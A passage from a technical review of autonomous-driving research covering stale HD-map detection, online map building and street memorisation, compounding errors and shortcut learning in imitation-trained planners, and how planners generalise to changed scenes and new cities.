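Training data for police gestures is scarce. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, found only one public dataset, with 21 acted videos, though a newer one was available for *RSC-GestureNet*. Ordinary driving recordings do not easily fill the gap. Bossen and colleagues give the example of an officer who waves traffic forward while the light is green. A model trained on that recording cannot separate the officer's effect from the light's.

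### Detecting that a map is out of date

Mapmakers may deliberately leave temporary lane closures out of a map. *PAVE* (2026), which uses vision-language models to build road maps, instructs the models to keep a lane in the permanent map if only cones, barrels or temporary barriers close it, and to report the closure separately. This is sensible for a map meant to last, but it means that a map can meet its maker's standard and still include lanes that cars can't use today.

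Lambert and Hays made the same distinction when they built the first public dataset of real map changes, part of the Argoverse collection. It contains 1,043 drives in six US cities, averaging 54 seconds each. More than 200 of them pass a place where lanes or pedestrian crossings no longer match the map. Lambert and Hays left out temporary closures because they thought the car should handle those by detecting cones and barriers itself.

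Permanent changes were rare. Lambert and Hays divided each city into squares with 30-metre sides. Over five months, about 7 in every 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. With so few real changes to train on, they made synthetic ones by editing accurate maps, for instance deleting a crossing or changing the colour of a line. A network received the camera image and a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint, and classified the pair as matching or not.

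They scored it by mean accuracy, the average of its accuracy on changed scenes and its accuracy on unchanged ones, so guessing scores 50%. The best version scored about 84% on synthetic changes and 73% on real ones. On real data, it was right for 72% of changed scenes and 74% of unchanged ones.

The network would be less useful on the road than these figures suggest. Lambert and Hays estimate the chance of meeting a changed square at about 5.5 in 100,000. At that rate, if the network made one decision per square, it would raise about 6,500 false alarms for every real change it caught. Combining many images of the same place would help, but they say such a network is still far from accurate enough for use in a car.

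Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RTMap*, tested a newer system on added and removed crossings from the same dataset. It detected 48.9% of the changes and reached a mean accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 54.1% for the original method. The newer system's accuracy was only about seven points better than guessing, although the paper describes its performance as robust.

Other researchers have the network correct the old map directly. *Mind the map!* (2023) damages accurate maps, for instance by deleting half the crossings and lane dividers, and trains a network to restore the maps from sensor data. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), given here out of 100. A network scores well by drawing the lines that exist, and no others, close to their true positions.

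In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested map-prediction networks at the self-driving company Nuro. They gave the networks a 2020 map and 1,240 scenes recorded in 2023, all on roads that had changed since the map was made. A network trained only with accurate maps had learned to copy its input, but it still scored 82 because most of each scene had not changed. Training with lightly damaged maps raised the score on real changes to 86, compared with 99 on synthetic ones. The network trained this way could follow a moved kerb or driveway, but it reproduced the old map where there was a new road or median.

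In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) scored the changed and unchanged parts of a map separately. They edited the training maps by hand to resemble real roadworks and redesigns, which cut the gap in change-detection accuracy between edited maps and real changes from 36.0 percentage points to 3.5. Redrawing the changed parts of the map remained much harder than detecting the changes. The most detailed version of their network scored 78.5 on unchanged elements and 14.0 on changed ones. Its overall score of 78.8 did not reveal the poor result on changed elements.

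### Building the map while driving

A car could avoid relying on an outdated map by drawing its own, which is called online mapping. A network extracts features from each camera image, then transfers them to a grid that represents the road from above. The transfer is difficult because a single image contains no direct measurement of depth. Some networks estimate a depth for each pixel and place its features in the matching grid cell. Others start from a cell and use the camera's position and angle to collect features from the pixels where that cell should appear. A decoder then turns the grid into lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings, each represented as a line through a series of points.

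To score the result, researchers measure the average distance between each predicted line and the true one. They count a prediction as correct within a tolerance, then average over three tolerances:

mAP = (AP₀.₅ + AP₁.₀ + AP₁.₅) / 3

where the subscripts are in metres and AP is the average precision at each. A lane divider that is 1.2 metres out still earns credit at the loosest tolerance, although that is about a third of a lane.

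Like the planners tested on NAVSIM, many of these networks have memorised streets. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that about 80% of the validation scenes in nuScenes lie within five metres of a training scene, as do 45% of those in Argoverse 2, a larger set of recordings from six US cities. They split each dataset again so that training and test scenes came from separate areas of the same cities, with a similar mix of districts, and then retrained existing networks.

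The score of MapTRv2, the strongest camera-based network on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When whole cities were reserved for testing, its average score was 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. The smaller fall on Argoverse 2 may be because that dataset covers about 17 square kilometres, compared with 5 for nuScenes.

Harder test streets could explain some of the fall, since the new division changed the test scenes as well as the training scenes, but a second experiment makes it unlikely that they explain most of it. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes images from the same drives. The score rose by up to 24.9 points when the training and test streets overlapped but by at most 0.7 when they were separate, which suggests that the extra images mainly helped the network memorize the places in its training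 data.

The loss can carry over to planning. Poh and colleagues repeated the test on nuScenes with SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that also outputs a map. Its map score fell by 59% on separate streets, and the collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Other planners may depend less on memory. When *Driving on Memory* (2026) removed the test locations from the training data of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, DrivoR's overall score rose slightly. Results for planning may be more mixed than those for mapping because a planner can score well without an exact map of the lane edges.

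Researchers have known about the overlap for three years, but they still publish scores on the original division. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images to the camera input, reports 84.9 on that division, but also warns that such scores may overstate generalisation and gives results on separate streets. The size of an improvement can also depend on the division. *MapLightning* (2026) beat an earlier network, MapTracker, by 5.5 points on separate nuScenes streets but by only 1.6 on the original division, where both networks could benefit from remembering streets seen in training.

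Memorisation could bring back the problem that online mapping is meant to remove. A network that had learned the example street before the roadworks might draw the old lane based on the surrounding buildings, much as an outdated HD map would supply it. An engineer can correct the street in an HD map, but has no simple way to correct it in a network's weights. This is an inference, because the experiments tested networks on new streets and not on learned streets that had since changed.

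### When a map helps and when it misleads

A stored map helps most where wear or snow hides the lane markings, and it is usually right because permanent lanes seldom move. In tests by Wild and colleagues, a network scored 39.4 without an old map and 77.7 with one. Some of that gain comes from copying the old map, which is correct where the road has not changed.

Errors from relying on the map and lane markings are concentrated at roadworks and redesigned junctions. The system can make these errors with high confidence because an outdated map and old paint agree with each other. Suppose each gives the right position for a lane 99 times in 100. Starting from even odds, a system that treated them as independent would put the odds that the lane is still there at 99 × 99, or about 9,800 to 1. But they are not independent, since both date from before the roadworks and moving the lane makes both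 wrong. The system is then overconfident about the old position, and a few cones have to provide enough evidence to correct it.

Fleets can shorten the delay by sharing what their cars detect. In Du and colleagues' tests on straight streets, combining several drives raised the map score from 45.6 after the second pass to 57.6 after the third. Sharing is more useful for a repainted junction than for a one-night closure, and it doesn't help the first car to reach new cones. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, 2025) instead trains a single network both with and without a stored map so that it can work in either condition.

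Removing the map would discard useful information even on the example street. The map still shows where the kerbs are, how wide the oncoming lane is and where the car's own lane resumes beyond the trench, which may not yet be in the cameras' view. The system needs to discard one stretch of the mapped lane and keep the rest of the map. Wild and colleagues' network scored 14.0 on that kind of local correction, in a test that covered only permanent changes.

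## Planners that copy familiar patterns

A driving system could detect every cone on the example street, the trench behind them and the oncoming traffic, and still take a bad path. The planner has to turn those positions into steering and speed, and most learned planners pick up this skill by copying recorded driving. Copying lets small errors compound, and it can also teach the planner to react to something that only happened to coincide with the right action in the recordings.

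### What imitation learning optimises

The expert that a model imitates may be a human driver or, in much simulator research, a rule-based program with access to the true position of everything in the scene. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version of imitation learning, looks for the policy π, a function from situations to actions, that minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where n is the number of examples, aᵢ is the expert's action in situation sᵢ, and ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the expert's.

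The sum covers only situations the expert encountered, and it has no term for the expert's reasons. If one model brakes because a pedestrian has stepped out and another brakes because of a coincidental cue, the sum is the same for both as long as their outputs match.

### How small errors compound

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how much it can cost to train only on the expert's own situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps in a drive. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, then

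J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

Take an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and a drive of T = 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the model would make εT = 0.1 of them per drive on average. The bound allows the equivalent of εT² = 10 extra bad steps, because the model has 100 chances to make its first mistake, each with probability 0.001, and that mistake can put the car in unfamiliar situations for up to 100 steps. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the same error rate gives a bound of 1,000, so every step could be bad. Since the number of bad steps can't exceed T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

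This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each prediction uses the previous prediction as input, so mistakes carry forward. With the values above, their formula for that problem gives about 4.7 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

To reduce compounding, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A model first trains on the expert's drives. It then drives itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. Those labels join the training set, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. The model therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Apart from a constant that does not grow with T, the bound on the extra cost becomes

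uεT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, this is 0.1 instead of 10. The comparison flatters DAgger a little, because ε now measures errors in the situations the model itself reaches, where a low error rate may be harder to achieve.

The advantage also depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. On a wide, empty road, the expert can correct a small swerve within a few steps, so u is small. Beside the trench on the example street, one wrong action could put the car in the hole, in which case u is close to T and the bound grows with T² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, no method that queries an expert can do better than behaviour cloning.

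Later work has narrowed the conditions under which the T² bound applies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that ordinary behaviour cloning can also keep the loss growing only in proportion to T. Their result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that a single model, used for all steps, is flexible enough to match the expert. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Under these conditions, doubling the length of a drive doubles the bound on the loss, whereas the bound would quadruple with a separate model for each step.

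The assumption that experts act consistently fits human drivers poorly, since one may slow early for a row of cones and another late. Foster and colleagues find that when experts' actions vary, growth with T² is unavoidable in general but can be avoided if mistakes are recoverable. They also expect behaviour cloning to be unstable in practice, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain this instability.

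All of these bounds compare the model with the expert in the environment that supplied the training data. In an unfamiliar scene, the error rate ε is probably higher from the first step, and any compounding starts from that higher rate.

### Pushing planners off course

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well planners recover from errors. One track of the benchmark tests planners in new cities, and another disturbs the car's controls. The benchmark runs in closed loop and gives planners lists of objects instead of images, so perception errors don't affect the results.

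In the recovery track, the simulator adds an error to the planner's acceleration and steering commands at every step. In one version, the errors are independent, like jitter in the controls. In the other, they persist for a while, as they would in a crosswind or with misaligned wheels. The persistent error x changes from one step to the next by

x_new = x − θxΔt + σ√Δt · z

where Δt is the length of a step, z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, σ sets the strength and θ = 2 per second pulls the error back towards zero. An error therefore fades over roughly half a second. At the highest level, σ is 0.3 for the steering rate, in radians per second, and 1.5 for acceleration, in metres per second squared.

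The table gives scores out of 100 at the highest level of error. The tests used the standard validation scenes, with other road users following their recorded paths. The score combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.

| Planner | How it works | No added error | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
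| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with a rule-based correction | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

Without added errors, four of the five planners scored within about four points of each other. Under persistent errors, the three that learned by imitation lost 29 to 42 points, and CaRL lost seven. Persistent errors hurt every planner more than independent ones did, even though under the equation they are only about half as large at any given moment. Independent errors partly cancel out, while a persistent error pushes the car the same way for several steps. In one run, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

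Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL did better because reinforcement learning had given it practice at recovering from its own deviations. The imitation planners had also trained on artificially disturbed positions, but this was not enough to match CaRL. However, CaRL was the only reinforcement-learning planner in the test, and its training rewarded much the same things as the benchmark's score, so its advantage could come from either the recovery practice or this overlap. PDM-Closed lost 22 points even though it was not trained by imitation, so imitation cannot explain all of the lost points. The added errors are a standard stress test and do not reproduce the faults of any particular car.

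### Shortcuts and causal confusion

More practice at recovery would not help a planner that has learned to react to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined driving models. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the model that receives the dashboard image drives worse despite having more information, because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light comes on only after the car brakes, so the model may never start braking.

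A planner that learns to brake because the car's own brake light is on shows causal confusion, which means it treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. The light is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is high because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Testing whether the light causes braking requires P(brake | do(light on)), the probability that the driver brakes when someone switches the light on by hand. If the driver ignores the light, switching it on does not make braking more likely. Recordings alone may not separate the two probabilities, because in them the light is on only when the driver has been braking.

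Training might not remove such a shortcut, because copying the previous action can be very accurate. If a driver brakes once for three seconds during a minute recorded at ten frames a second, a model that repeats the previous frame's action is wrong on only two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends. It is 99.7% accurate, but it would never brake on its own.

The same thing happens in experiments. When De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen of the video game Pong, the model's predictions on recorded games improved, but it played worse. They also cite another group's experiment with two driving models in *Grand Theft Auto V*, identical except that one received the car's recent path. That model was better at predicting recorded driving, but it averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4 and drove little more than half as far. The collision counts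 varied widely between runs, but the model without the path did better on every measure of actual driving.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then finding the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert. In their tests, this method needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger. Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes this family of problems as unsolved. One example is a model that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the paper, each known example has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of querying an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

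### PlanT 2.0 and a standard set of roadworks

In an ordinary end-to-end model, it is hard to tell a shortcut from a perception error. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids this problem by using a planner without cameras or lidar. The CARLA simulator gives the planner the true positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians, cones and other objects, along with a coarse map. Researchers can then move one object and check how the planned path changes. The planner learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, and outscored the leading sensor-based models on Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark.

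CARLA's standard roadworks consist of a large warning sign and a group of cones in the car's lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved them to the opposite lane, and then to the right of the car's lane. Both times, PlanT 2.0 planned to swerve as though they were still in its way. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign in the lane, the planner did not plan to avoid it. It had apparently learned to swerve whenever cones appeared in roughly the usual arrangement, whether or not they blocked its path.

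PlanT 2.0 also copied the path the expert took when changing lanes, which was always much the same. So when the researchers placed the car closer to the roadworks, the planner did not steer more sharply, and its path led into the roadworks.

Another shortcut, speeding up when the car is already turned outwards, would be dangerous on the example street. In the training data, the expert pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so a car turned outwards always had a clear road. When Gerstenecker and colleagues manually turned the car in scenes with oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving at an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees. A car that had begun to cross the centre line might therefore continue even if a van had just appeared.

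Removing an input to prevent one shortcut can lead a planner to learn another. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not give PlanT 2.0 the car's current speed, because causal confusion made it drive worse with that input. The planner then seemed to estimate the speed from the speed limit. As they raised the limit, its planned stopping point moved closer to a pedestrian crossing the road, which suggests that it was planning for a faster car that needed more distance to stop.

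PlanT 2.0 was trained only on successful driving, so it had no examples of what to do after a crash. It often accelerated after a collision and hit something else.

Some of these faults may be specific to CARLA or to this expert. The researchers expected most of them to appear in sensor-based models too, because those models learn from similar data in the same simulator.

### Fail2Drive's paired routes

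Standard CARLA benchmarks were unsuited to testing that prediction because models usually train on the same kinds of scene. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes the same overlap in Bench2Drive's simulated towns and describes Bench2Drive as closer to a "training" benchmark than a strict zero-shot test.

In April 2026 Gerstenecker and colleagues released Fail2Drive, a benchmark with 100 pairs of routes and 17 new classes of scene. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road, starting points and traffic. One presents a situation from standard CARLA, and the other makes one planned change to it. For example, one route might have the standard roadworks and its partner the same roadworks without the sign. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the change. All the routes are in one large simulated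 town. They average 219 metres, so each tests one situation and errors have little time to compound.

The benchmark uses two main scores. The driving score for a route is

DS = RC × p₁ × p₂ × …

where RC is the percentage of the route completed and each p is a penalty for an infraction. Wang and colleagues list penalties of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A model that finishes the route but hits one car therefore scores 60. The success rate, SR, is the share of routes completed without an infraction. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a later system tested on Fail2Drive, excludes minimum-speed infractions and driving outside the route's lane from this count. To combine the two scores, Gerstenecker and colleagues use their harmonic mean:

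HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

This is closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot do well by completing its routes if it hits things on the way.

They tested seven learned models, running each with three random seeds. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Main inputs | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
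| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |

The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms (the mean of the last column), or about 15 percentage points. The relative figure can mislead, since Orion had the smallest fall but still failed on more than half of the changed routes.

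The models also ranked differently on the changed routes. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on familiar routes but fell to second, behind TransFuser++. SimLingo fell from second to fourth, which suggests that pretraining on images and text does not by itself prevent such failures. Later systems with vision-language components have improved on these results, although Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, developed theirs partly on Fail2Drive.

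Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a rule-based expert with access to the true scene. Its success rate was 97.0% on familiar routes and 95.3% on changed ones. This is only weak evidence that rules generalise better than learned models, because the researchers had extended the expert specifically to handle the new scenes. But it does show that nearly all of the changed routes given to the learned models could be completed.

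### Which changes did the most damage

Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the new scenes into four categories and averaged the change in harmonic mean over the four strongest models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They excluded the others for performing poorly on familiar routes. UniAD's score for steering around obstacles, for example, rose by 84% when the obstacles were unfamiliar, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

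The four models did worst in scenes that called for behaviour rare in their training, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or following people walking in the lane. Their scores fell by an average of 53.6% in these scenes, compared with 33.6% when they had to steer around unseen obstacles and 7.2% when they had to brake for unfamiliar objects or signs. Scores barely changed when the models only had to ignore something irrelevant, such as pedestrians standing on the pavement.

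The fall in the behaviour figure reflects both unfamiliarity and the difficulty of handling any obstacle, because the familiar route paired with a blocked road has none. The steering comparison is fairer because the familiar route usually contains a standard obstacle that the car must also pass. Even these familiar obstacles were hard for the models, whose calculated scores on them were between 56 and 68.

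Performance fell only slightly when the task was braking, which is encouraging. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD still stopped at signs partly covered by stickers or snow, and the models often braked for animals even though their training had included only people. HiP-AD was more likely to classify an animal as a pedestrian if its legs were clearly visible, and it had more difficulty with pigs and crocodiles. Braking for an obstacle seems to transfer better than steering around it, perhaps because braking requires much less knowledge of the object's shape and the free space beside it.

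Irrelevant objects still affected some models. With roadworks in a neighbouring lane, SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lanes, but usually continued straight. PlanT 2.0 swerved fully, as it had in the earlier study. It also swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, where a standard CARLA scene might have a cone.

### Planning failures and perception failures

The roadworks tests show that a planner can depend on a single cue. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. The simulator had given it the sign's true position, so a detection error could not be the cause. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. On the example street, PlanT 2.0 or TransFuser++ might handle a closure marked with both a sign and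 cones, but drive into the same closure if the crew had left out the marker it depends on.

Each class of scene has about six pairs, and each variant has fewer, so a fall to 0 may be based on only a few routes. The result for PlanT 2.0 is still convincing, because the researchers had found the same dependence on cones when they examined its planned paths in the earlier study.

Some other failures began in perception. The benchmark blocks lanes with unfamiliar objects, many of them large and plainly visible. TransFuser++ scored 23 on these scenes, and the other three models scored 11 or 12. In one case, the obstacle was clear in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model did not output a bounding box for it. Lidar measures the distance to a surface, but the network has to learn which surfaces belong to obstacles, and its training had covered only a small set of obstacles.

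TransFuser++ also failed in a scene that it had perceived correctly. It detected a vehicle across a fully blocked road but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. PlanT 2.0 also struggled on blocked roads, where its score fell by 69.5% even though the simulator gave it the position of every vehicle. The models should have stopped and waited 60 seconds for the simulator to clear the road, but their training had included only obstacles that a car could pass.

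In the hardest test, a wall, usually printed with a photograph of another road, blocked the road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo, which relies on one camera, planned a path along the road in the photograph. The photograph does not explain every failure, since TransFuser++ had lidar and PlanT 2.0 had no camera.

When people were walking in the lane ahead, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit them in 87% of runs. It correctly slowed down but failed to stop when the people paused. SimLingo also outputs written descriptions of what it is doing, and these often mentioned following a car or a cyclist when there was none, probably because those were the usual reasons for driving slowly in its training data.

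For a modular system, these results mean that improving the object detector might not reduce the planner's failures. The same probably holds for end-to-end models, though their perception and planning failures are harder to separate. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that a model has to handle such changes in CARLA before anyone can expect it to handle them on real roads, but that success in CARLA would not be enough.

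### When stopping scores worse than crashing

A low score on a blocked road can mean that the model stopped too early, tried to squeeze through or never reacted. The driving score can also be higher for the wrong choice. A car that stops at an obstacle 40% of the way along a route scores 40, while one that scrapes past a parked vehicle and finishes scores 60. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by clearing its blocked roads after a minute and by including the success rate in its harmonic mean, but the driving score still makes up half of that mean.

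In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two cars in the CARLA simulator and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. They ran each driving model three times at each of the four narrowest gaps, which were too small to pass through safely. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 of these runs, yet its average driving score was 52.2, higher than the 40.6 for TransFuser++, which stopped correctly every time.

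TransFuser++ can therefore stop at some blockages, although it did not do so reliably in Fail2Drive. HiP-AD stopped in 11 of its 12 runs. The parked cars may have looked more like the obstacles in the models' training data, or narrowing the gap step by step may have made the task easier. Either way, the Fail2Drive results do not show that these models never stop for a blocked road.

Bulat and colleagues propose a different score, which they call decision accuracy:

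½ × (share of clean passes when the way is open + share of stops when it is not)

A model that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always continues scores no more than that. Across several kinds of scene, the rule-based expert scored 0.74 and the best learned model, TFv6, scored 0.60. The expert hit a vending machine protruding into the lane in every run, even though there was always room to pass. A researcher who used the expert to check whether the scene was solvable would have wrongly concluded that it was not.

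The learned models also rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left across it, including those that reliably stopped at a closed gap between parked cars. The example street requires a similar decision because the temporary route uses the oncoming lane. A planner could stop correctly at the trench and then pull out around the cones into the path of a van.

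## New cities and changed appearance

A planner can learn shortcuts from a whole city as well as from a standard set of cones. In a camera-based end-to-end model, an image encoder turns pixels into features, which are numbers describing each part of the picture, and a planning head turns the features into a path. Training favours any feature that helps predict the recorded paths, even if it helps only in the city where the recordings were made.

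### How an encoder can learn a city

Suppose all the training drives come from Boston, where traffic keeps right. On a street 7 metres wide with one lane each way, the middle of the correct lane is 1.75 metres from the right-hand kerb. A model that learns to keep that distance will match the human drivers on every such street. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, the same rule puts the car in the middle of the oncoming lane, 3.5 metres from where it should be. Similarly, if wide roads in the training city have high speed limits, the model may learn to speed up on any wide road, whatever the speed limit.

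Adding a second city may not remove the shortcut. A model trained in both Boston and Singapore could choose its side of the road from arrows and oncoming cars, or it could keep left whenever there are tropical trees. Both methods work on test drives from those two cities. A test in London, which has left-hand traffic but no tropical trees, would show which method the model had learned. Most benchmarks use the same cities for training and testing, so they can hide this problem. They can still hide it after researchers remove the overlap between individual streets that inflates map-building scores.

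### Training in one city and testing in another

In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained planners in one city and tested them in others. Their open-loop test used an end-to-end model called LAW and the nuScenes dataset, which covers Boston and Singapore. LAW's standard encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

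When LAW was trained on driving in Boston, its average path error was 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, almost ten times as large. The collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. When it was trained in Singapore instead, its error rose only from 0.87 metres in Singapore to 1.11 metres in Boston. The usual mixed test did not reveal this problem. LAW trained on both cities had an error of 0.69 metres on that test.

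In Singapore, the Boston-trained model probably planned the wrong speed, or a path no car could follow, in addition to any error about which side of the road to use. Its error was already 3.55 metres at the one-second mark, further than a car in ordinary traffic could move sideways in that time. Naeinian and colleagues suggest that a model trained in right-hand traffic transfers badly to left-hand traffic, but the Singapore-trained model also had to change sides and did much better.

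Other models have lost much less accuracy on the same pair of cities. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained SparseDrive only in Boston. Its path error was 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained UniAD in Singapore and tested it in Boston, where its error was 1.05 metres, compared with 0.87 for a version trained on both cities. The score of a separate network, which labels the road layout around the car, fell much more, from 76.0 to 43.5 out of 100. The Singapore-only versions had less than half as many training images, so the new city does not explain the whole loss. The tenfold increase in error therefore applies to one model with one encoder, and is a poor estimate of how much accuracy models usually lose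 in a new city.

### What self-supervised encoders add

Naeinian and colleagues then replaced the encoder with self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images. MAE hides patches of an image and reconstructs the missing pixels. I-JEPA predicts the features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. DINOv2 learns to produce matching features for different views of the same image. None of this training uses driving paths, so it does not train the encoder to favour cues that predict how people drive in one city.

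The best result came from an I-JEPA encoder pretrained on nuScenes images. After the model was trained on driving in Boston, its error was 0.79 metres in Boston and 0.95 in Singapore, and its collision rate was slightly lower in Singapore. When it was trained on driving in Singapore with the same encoder, its error was 2.50 metres in Singapore and 3.50 in Boston. A version pretrained on square images did well when trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, but had an error of about 4 metres when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. No encoder in the study transferred well both ways. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

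Since nuScenes contains both cities, the encoder had probably trained on pictures of the test city, although the test is still zero-shot for driving. A company could copy the method by collecting unlabelled video in a new city before launching there. This is cheaper than collecting and labelling drives, but it still requires local data.

The second test used NAVSIM's four cities. Naeinian and colleagues call this test closed-loop, although NAVSIM is not a full simulator. The table gives scores out of 100 for the camera-and-lidar model TransFuser with its standard encoder.

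| Training city | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The average score in unseen cities ranged from 48.9 for the Singapore-trained model to 56.8 for the Boston-trained one. But the Singapore-trained model also had the lowest score in Singapore, below three models trained entirely in right-hand traffic. It had less than six hours of training data, which probably hurt its performance more than the change of city did. The clearest evidence of a local advantage is in Boston, where the Boston-trained model beat the Las Vegas-trained one by 6.3 points with a sixth of the data.

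Naeinian and colleagues report a gain of up to 4% from self-supervised pretraining, although some of their city-by-city scores imply slightly more. The gain was most consistent in a version of TransFuser without lidar. There, an MAE encoder pretrained on driving images raised the Boston-trained model's average in the three unseen cities from 54.0 to 59.2. A model with the standard encoder, trained on all four cities, averaged 76.2 on the same three. In the version with lidar, the MAE encoder lowered the Singapore-trained model's average from 48.9 to 33.8.

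Training on several cities seems to help more than changing the encoder. When Poh and colleagues left only Pittsburgh out of NAVSIM's training data, their planners scored about 11 points lower there. In the table, training on a single other city lowers the Pittsburgh score by more than 20 points. The comparison is rough because the planners and the amounts of data differ.

Fang and colleagues tried to adapt SparseDrive during the drive. Their method compares the position the model predicted a moment ago with where the car actually went. It then adjusts about 0.1% of the model's parameters and keeps the change only if it would have improved the earlier prediction. This removed 10% to 36% of the extra path error in Singapore. However, a human drove the car in these recordings, so the model's predictions were compared with correct driving. If the model were steering, the car would follow the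 model's own path, and the comparison could make a mistaken prediction look correct.

### Which changes hurt, and whether the harm adds up

A new city can differ in light, weather, roads and traffic all at once. Mallak and Maalouf separated these factors in VISTA, a simulator that redraws real recordings from the car's new position. They trained their main models on rural roads on dry summer days, with cars as the only other traffic. Each test lasted up to 200 steps, or just under seven seconds.

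Moving from rural to urban roads reduced performance by about 31%, as much as moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and rain by about 7%. Moving from summer to autumn reduced it by 10%, and moving from autumn to spring by 85%. The autumn model was trained on a single drive, which may explain much of the 85% drop.

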